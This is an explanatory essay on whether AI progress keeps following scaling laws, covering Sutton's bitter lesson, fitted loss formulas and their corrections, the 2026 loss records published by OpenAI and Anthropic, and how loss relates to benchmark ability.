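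Suppose there are eight inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", and training reveals seven of the labels. Two labellings fit the training data, one with "yes" for the eighth input and one with "no". Any prediction for that input is right for one labelling and wrong for the other, so the learner's average accuracy across the two is 50 percent, the same as a coin toss. A learner can beat chance only if some labellings are more likely than others and its assumptions favour the likely ones.

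The theorem is compatible with Sutton's advice. It doesn't favour knowledge that people design, because its averaging cancels the advantage of a table of phonemes as well as that of a generic network. The averaging also gives equal weight to vast numbers of labellings that have no pattern, and a learner in the actual world doesn't need to do well on those. The bias such a learner needs may therefore be very general, such as a preference for simple rules. In Thompson and colleagues' simulation, a preference for using few variables cut the number of observations the flexible model needed from 1,500 to 175, without specifying which variables mattered.

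### Which structure might be missing

Goyal and Bengio cite the theorem, but they don't base their case for more structure on it alone. They argue that larger data sets and more compute are "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases" if AI is to adapt to new conditions from a few examples, as people do. They point out that current systems already contain several of these biases. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input, treats the input as a set with no built-in order. Even pretraining relies on the assumption that the raw data carry information about the tasks the model will face later.

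The biases they would add come from human conscious reasoning. In their view, a system should represent the world with a small number of causally related variables, expect each statement to link only a few of them, and store knowledge as general rules that apply to many objects. It should also expect that when conditions change, only one or a few causes have changed. They contrast E = mc², which should hold everywhere, with a rule that a country's output grows 5 percent a year, which may fail when conditions there change.

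Knowing causal structure can help a model adapt to new conditions with less data. For example, altitude affects temperature, but heating a town doesn't raise its altitude. One model could learn how common each altitude is and how temperature depends on altitude, while another learns how common each temperature is and how altitude depends on temperature. Both can fit the same records equally well. If both models are then used in a more mountainous country, the first has to relearn only how common each altitude is, while the second has to relearn both parts. Bengio's group tested this in simulations with abstract variables, and the model that matched the true direction of cause adapted faster. Its advantage was clearest after 10 to 30 new examples, and with enough data both models recovered completely.

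In the experiment, causal structure helped when new examples were scarce, but the advantage was temporary. Goyal and Bengio expect this to hold generally, writing that even good biases may help less on very large data sets. They also admit that how to combine their proposals in one efficient system is an open question, and that scaling up networks may help too.

In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviews 186 papers to assess whether language models can replace specialised ones. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried text-like representations, found them insufficient and added structure back. In chemistry, models given molecules as strings of characters couldn't reliably track rings and branches, so researchers attached tools that represent the molecule as a graph. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated".

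The review shows that giving a language model every kind of data as text often works less well than using a specialised system. This finding is weaker evidence against general learning methods, because a large generic network could learn from the molecules or tables directly. Rezaee's own counterexample is TabPFN, a model for tables that gets its assumptions mainly from pretraining on a huge range of artificial tasks. A defender of Sutton would say that TabPFN learned those assumptions, and Brooks would presumably reply that people designed the artificial tasks.

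### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever helped start the rush to scale, so his change of emphasis in November 2025 attracted attention. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because more data and compute reliably produced a better model. But the data are finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

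Sutskever considers generalisation the most fundamental problem. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student, who also does well after only 100 hours of practice, will probably have the better career. A teenager learns to drive in about 10 hours, though Sutskever grants that evolution may have prepared human vision and movement for the task.

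That explanation doesn't work for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped people for them. Sutskever infers that people probably have better learning machinery in general and "not so much a complicated prior". This puts him closer to Sutton than to Goyal and Bengio. He thinks something is missing and expects it to be a better way of learning, but he declined to describe his ideas about it.

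Sutskever argued that new ideas don't need the largest computers. He pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became dominant because it kept working well at higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. On that account, researchers can find new methods without the largest computers, but they have to scale those methods up to learn which are worth keeping.

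He also told Patel that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out", although they would continue to improve. Three days later he clarified that progress from scaling won't stall but something important will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

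### How the predictions have fared

Thompson and colleagues expected computational limits to constrain deep learning soon, but for language models they were wrong about the timing. GPT-3 appeared in the same year as their paper, and OpenAI then used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would require greater efficiency as well as more compute, since by the estimates Ord cites, better algorithms supplied about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute.

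Projections that hold methods fixed have done badly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected that AI-written programs would pass their tests about 65 percent of the time with a training budget of $10 million, 75 percent with $100 million, and only 90 percent with a trillion dollars. But record pass rates had already exceeded those numbers, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

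In February 2026 Ord expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. But progress sped up in 2026 at one leading developer, Anthropic. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Ord's forecast for 2026 therefore looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. His claim about compute is harder to judge, because the speed-up came largely from another source, which he had named in *The Scaling Paradox* as a reason to push through a period of inefficient scaling. His forecast for 2027 is still open.

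Brooks warned that learning everything from data would make AI impractical and was not a sustainable way to make progress. So far the approach has produced the most capable systems, although, as he said, only organizations with very large budgets can afford them. His point that the human effort moves elsewhere has held up better. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new RL training environments, which people have to choose and design.

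The evidence for Goyal and Bengio's prediction is mixed. Language models can now learn many tasks from a few examples in a prompt, without the causal modules the two proposed. Rezaee found such models competitive at some predictions from very little data. But in late 2025 Sutskever judged that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever's claim that scaling would keep delivering improvements has held for a year. The claim that something important is missing can't be confirmed until someone builds a system that has it. SSI has meanwhile sought scale as well as ideas. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that SSI had a new supply of computing power. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and might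 soon show its first product.

### The points in dispute

Sutton and his critics disagree on six questions that measurements can help to answer:

1. **Does prediction loss keep falling as training grows?** A high floor would count against Sutton. A steady fall would leave Ord's cost argument standing.
2. **Does ability follow loss?** If small reductions in loss bring large gains in ability, the millionfold price of a halving matters much less.
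3. **Does reinforcement learning saturate?** Much of the case for continued progress after pretraining depends on RL, and Ord expects its gains to become unaffordable.
4. **Does search keep paying?** Extra computation at the time of use might go on solving harder problems, or it might only repeat the same failures at greater cost.
5. **Does structure change the slope?** A head start worth a fixed multiple of compute loses its importance as budgets grow. A better exponent doesn't: at 0.10 instead of 0.05, halving the error takes 1,024 times more compute instead of a million.
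6. **Will the inputs last?** Even a curve with no ceiling stops rising when developers run out of chips, data or money.

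## Whether prediction loss keeps falling as training grows

Pretraining loss is probably the most carefully measured quantity in this dispute, because developers use it to plan their most expensive training runs. Most published measurements come from models far smaller than today's largest, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released their loss records.

### How researchers measure a scaling law

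A scaling law for pretraining is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss for a certain model size, amount of text or compute. The same compute can produce different losses, depending on how developers divide it between model size and text. A budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on about 17 billion tokens, one with 400 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, or one with 1.6 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. A model that is too small can't store enough of the patterns in the text, and a model that is too large is trained on too little text. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a U, and the bottom of the U is the best loss for that budget. Researchers repeat this at several budgets and fit a curve through the lowest points.

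In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. They described three stages: with very little data a network does hardly better than guessing, then error follows the power law, and finally it levels off at a floor.

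The OpenAI curves that Ord used come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. They found that when compute grows tenfold, developers should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on modest amounts of text.

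Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

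Porian and colleagues (2024) later reproduced both results and traced the disagreement to three details of the OpenAI study. The OpenAI team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, spent too long raising the learning rate at the start of small runs, and not retuned the training settings for each model size. When Porian and colleagues corrected these, they got Hoffmann's answer. The smooth law that the OpenAI team had found across several orders of magnitude therefore described a way of training that wasted compute.

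### What Hoffmann's formula predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula with three terms:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor. The second is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

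1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

For Gopher, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by about 0.09.

With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, the formula predicts

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

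The excess over the floor falls from 0.247 to 0.124, so 100 times more compute halves it. The millionfold increase that Ord calculated is for halving the total loss on a curve without a floor. Under Hoffmann's formula, 100 times more compute reduces the total loss by only 6 percent, and the total can never halve. An OpenAI-style law with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor would cut the loss by 21 percent, from 1.94 to 1.54, which is below the floor in Hoffmann's formula.

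The coefficients themselves turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the same formula again. They noticed that the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The program that fitted the original formula had stopped before reaching the best coefficients. The corrected formula is

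L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

| Parameters | Tokens | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 at 100 times Chinchilla's compute, slightly below the corrected fit's floor of 1.817. Both fits describe the same experiments, but a developer could reach 1.814 with a large but affordable budget under the original fit and could not reach it with any budget under the corrected one.

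The correction also removes an inconsistency in the original paper. If a developer has divided a budget well, 1 percent more parameters should reduce the loss by the same amount as 1 percent more text. Under the original formula, extra text would have helped Chinchilla about 1.6 times as much as extra parameters, so by that formula, DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more text. Under the corrected formula, the two effects are nearly equal, which agrees with the division Hoffmann and colleagues found by their other methods.

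### The floor under text

A model's loss on text can't fall below the text's unpredictability. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated this limit for English by asking people to guess a passage one letter at a time, and got between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats per token is 2.4 bits per token, or about 0.6 bits per letter if a token averages four characters. That is at the bottom of Shannon's range, although he used different text and a simplified alphabet.

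A floor above zero rules out the no-limit reading of Sutton's claim for loss. The best-possible reading can still hold if the method's floor equals the true unpredictability of the text, but nobody knows either number. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the original estimate of the floor and 0.16 above the corrected one, so researchers have never reached the floor and infer it from the shape of the curve. A formula with a slightly higher floor and a larger exponent can fit the same runs as one with a lower floor and a smaller exponent, as the two versions of Hoffmann's formula show.

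The floor also depends on the test. A name that can't be predicted from one paragraph may be obvious from the previous chapter, so a model that can take in more text at once has a lower floor. Computer code, with its fixed grammar and repeated names, is usually easier to predict than a novel. The floor even changes with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because a longer token takes more information to predict. A floor of 1.69 on DeepMind's text therefore can't be used to estimate how low the loss could go on OpenAI's code. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who published the company's record, lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

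### Where the exponents come from

Deriving the power law from how networks learn would give researchers a better reason to trust it beyond the measured range. Several theorists have tried, starting from different features of the data.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from its dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function by dividing its inputs into N cells and fitting a straight piece in each. Along a line, ten times more cells make each cell ten times narrower. On a flat surface, they make each cell only about three times narrower, and in d dimensions the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight piece grows with the square of the cell's width, and the squared error with the fourth power, so the loss falls as

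N^(−4/d)

With more dimensions, the same increase in parameters reduces the loss by less. The OpenAI study's exponent for parameters, 0.076, would correspond to about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea on small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could measure the dimension separately, and it predicted the exponents well. The dimension of human language is much harder to measure.

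In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) assume instead that prediction consists of many separate skills, such as closing a bracket or knowing the capital of Peru. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most commonly needed ones first. If the k-th most common skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^(−1.1), the skills missing after the first n contribute a loss proportional to about n^(−0.1). Learning ten times as many skills then reduces that loss by about 21 percent. The total loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly, because many small drops add up.

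Another explanation is that much of the data is redundant. Once a network has seen a million pictures of dogs, another random one teaches it very little. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues showed mathematically that, for a simple learner, this redundancy makes error fall as a power law, and that keeping only the informative examples could make it fall exponentially with the amount of data kept. When they discarded the less informative pictures from standard image collections, error did fall faster than a power law.

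None of this guarantees the law will continue. The dimension argument holds only if the network keeps resolving finer detail of the same kind. The skills argument depends on how common the rare skills are, and nobody has counted the ones today's models lack. If frequency drops off faster among the rarer skills, loss will approach its floor sooner than the power law predicts. Sorscher's result also gives developers a way to do better than the law predicts by changing what they train on. All three explanations make the exponent depend on the data, so a law measured on one collection of text may not hold for next year's.

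### Laws that bend

In the OpenAI study, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that if compute kept growing, their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated, with a large margin of error, that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature in their best results on logarithmic axes, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones.

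In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for curves that bend. It smoothly joins several power laws, each with its own exponent, and fits many curves that a single power law does not. Suppose the gap between the loss and its floor falls with an exponent of 0.15 up to 10^24 operations and 0.05 beyond. A researcher with data up to 10^23 would predict that the gap halves between 10^24 and 10^26, but it would shrink by only 21 percent. No formula can reveal a sharp bend that lies beyond the data. A more flexible formula also takes more training runs to fit, because it has more numbers to estimate.

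The most impressive public extrapolation of prediction loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to small models trained with the same method as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. Because OpenAI varied the compute and kept the method fixed, the test isolates the effect of compute and is strong evidence for that method over a factor of 10,000. It doesn't cover the next factor of 10,000, and OpenAI has published no equally clear test for its later models.

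### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2025 many people in the field believed that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement, and Sutskever's remarks about the end of the age of scaling reflected that belief. Outsiders could not check it against the developers' loss figures, because the developers kept them secret.

That changed on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He hopes developers will agree on limits to loss as a way of pacing AI development. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor, because a compressor can use a good predictor's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes.

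The measure is log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token, averaged over the whole test. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own record, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool and stresses that it doesn't depend on the RL that follows pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists Anthropic's loss values and several of OpenAI's in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two oldest OpenAI figures in the table come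 from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss on the developer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
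| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

OpenAI's losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 percent for the internal model. Anthropic's lower losses don't show that its models predict better, because the companies use different tests and tokenizers. The relative changes are somewhat more informative. From the first model listed to the internal one, OpenAI's loss fell by 26 percent and Anthropic's by 28 percent.

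OpenAI's progress was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, though 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. The faster rate is based on about nine months of releases.

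机器之心 also describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the released models in the table show at most a mild acceleration. Their loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 is dated to September, as in 机器之心, or 0.022 if it is dated to Anthropic's announcement in November. The acceleration is clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models, which had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly two to three times the rate for released models, but it is based on three models over three months.

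### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Testing every model on the same code reduces this problem, because an unusually difficult file raises the loss of all of them.

The tokenizer is a more serious worry. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a loss per token about 5 percent higher, because the same total error is divided among fewer tokens. A real improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would then look like almost no improvement. Correcting for an error of this size would make the decline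 in the slow period steeper and reduce the later acceleration from sevenfold to about fourfold. But the tokenizer changed almost two years too early to cause the fall in 2026.

Others object that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would overstate their general improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on web text, code and a mixture of other material. After correcting for their different tokenizers, he found that the models' scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that the fall in loss is limited to code. But these models came from other companies, so OpenAI could still have shifted towards code, and only its results on ordinary text would settle the matter.

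Changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining can also raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, Kaplan warns in 机器之心's account. He was worried that developers might do this to stay under an agreed limit, but the same change made for other reasons would also distort a historical curve. Explaining a fall as large as OpenAI's would take several such changes, all in the same direction, and Anthropic's internal models improved in the same months. Measurement problems therefore probably cast more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on whether it happened.

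### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

AI-assisted research is the explanation with the largest consequences, because if models now help to find better training methods, each generation could speed up the next. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports this, since it attributed most of that company's faster progress to AI help. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI's pretraining. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If OpenAI expects most of the effect of AI research in 2027, it's hard to argue that AI research was the main cause of a fall that began in early 2026.

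*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a new model, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity for which it had previously lacked a working method. The largest training runs usually take three to four months, and gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for one or more larger runs, perhaps overlapping. gw presents this as the hypothesis that other explanations must improve on, but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

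The loss figures fit gw's account fairly well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.149 in about 44 months, or 0.041 a year. If the same improvements had arrived evenly, there would have been no flat period and no sudden fall. Anthropic's released models show neither a comparable flat period before 2026 nor a sudden fall. This suggests that OpenAI's bend is so sharp mostly for reasons specific to OpenAI. The faster improvement of Anthropic's internal models is harder to explain as a backlog, so AI assistance probably played a larger role there.

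Larger training runs are part of gw's account, but OpenAI has not published the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much those runs contributed. Anthropic has disclosed a little more. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, said outsiders often overestimate the figure. Kaplan thinks recent gains have come mostly from better algorithms, so much so that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than the compute used to train it. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data also use it.

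If gw is right that the fast pace came from OpenAI working through a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast pace should last or increase. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The internal model's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the pace METR measured after February 2026, or in almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

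### A curve against time is not a curve against compute

All of these explanations can be partly true because both companies' charts have dates on the horizontal axis. Between one model and the next, a developer may use more compute, better text and a better training method, and the charts show only the combined effect.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated some of these influences at a small scale. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would not have been a fair measure when the training text varied. The newer text improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes as much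 as a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, and adding their effects accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

If the gains from better text and better methods multiply, together they would have helped a developer with a constant budget as much as about 44 times more compute. In Hoffmann's original formula, that much extra compute removes more than two-fifths of the excess loss. The developer could therefore have published a steadily falling loss curve without increasing its compute.

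The proportions may differ at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can learn from a bigger and messier dataset. They also point out that many improvements in model design matter because they keep very large runs stable. An experiment at 10^19 operations can't detect that benefit, since runs of that size rarely break down.

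The fall in loss over time is still good evidence against the claim that pretraining had reached its limit. If it had, neither company could have lowered its loss as it did in 2026, whatever the cause. Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining "is not plateauing", but he would also like to see the same loss plotted against training compute, which is the plot needed to test Sutton's claim.

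Without it, the flat part of OpenAI's curve is as hard to interpret as the steep part. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but if gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, that period doesn't test the scaling law. The steep fall of 2026 could come from a series of new methods, each of which levels off quickly when scaled on its own. Suppose one method can never get loss below 0.80 and its successor can never get it below 0.70. A developer that switched from the first to the second could report a fall from 0.82 to 0.72, even though ten times more compute would barely have lowered the loss with either method.

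## Whether lower loss and more training mean greater ability

OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics, science and programming between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that improvement can't have come from predicting text more accurately.

### Two models with the same loss

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained with RL to write out long reasoning before it answers. The two models had nearly equal pretraining losses, yet Lorica gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, a gap of 22 points. These scores are close to those in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025, the first version of GPT-4o scores 128.3 and o3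 scores 146.8, a gap of 18.5 points. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a later update with more models or benchmarks could explain the difference.

The table sets Epoch's scores beside the losses that OpenAI published.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score | Epoch's uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.3 | 118 to 131 |
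| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 131 to 139 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 146.8 | 144 to 149 |

Among the models in the first four rows, none of which is a reasoning model, a lower loss goes with a higher score. o3 breaks this pattern by scoring almost ten points above GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Its lead over GPT-4o is more than twice GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

Pretraining loss can't reflect what a model later learns from RL. Kaplan accordingly describes it as a way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, a narrower use than ranking finished models. However, o3's 18-point lead over GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because some of it comes from the extra computation o3 uses to write far more text per question.

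### How an index combines many benchmarks

ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have taken different tests. The basic formula gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit all the known results.

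Suppose model A scores 88 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a medium one, while model B scores 88 percent on the medium test and 50 percent on a hard one. If a = 1 for every test and the medium test's difficulty is set at 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2, and the easy and hard tests have difficulties of −2 and 2. The formula then predicts how each model would score on the test it didn't take: 12 percent for A on the hard test and 98 percent for B on the easy one. Because both models took the medium test, their abilities can be placed on the same scale. In the same way, an index can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026 through a chain of overlapping benchmarks.

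The zero and the size of a point on Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

### Predicting a single task from the loss

Even before RL, loss predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). From runs that used a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error of each of two larger models on a set of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 individual tasks (39 percent) in these data. On the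 others it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. They also found that small changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could change the apparent relationship between loss and performance.

These were small models, and some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for all of them. OpenAI had more success with GPT-4, predicting its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute.

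Some sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of such problems. At 95 percent per step it solves 60 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and found that most of the sudden jumps reported on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. But someone who needs the whole problem solved still gets the benefit all at once, and a developer can't predict from the loss alone when that will happen.

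### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks that show inverse scaling, where larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. One asked models to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorised the saying better and were more likely to finish it the usual way.

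In another task, hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether a bet had been a good decision. Paying $100 for a 1 percent chance of $500 is a bad bet even for someone who wins. In the worked examples shown to the models first, good bets had always won and bad ones had always lost. A model could therefore learn to judge a bet by either its odds or its result, and larger models more often used the result.

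Most of these declines didn't last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. GPT-4 later answered every hindsight-neglect question correctly. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tasks where performance recovered contain an easier, misleading task. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the misleading one, and the largest can distinguish it from the intended one.

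A researcher who extrapolated from the contest's results would have been wrong about most of the tasks. Extrapolating from rising curves calls for the same caution, since the smaller models' scores did not show where the trend would reverse.

### Task length as a measure of ability

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a person needs for the task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

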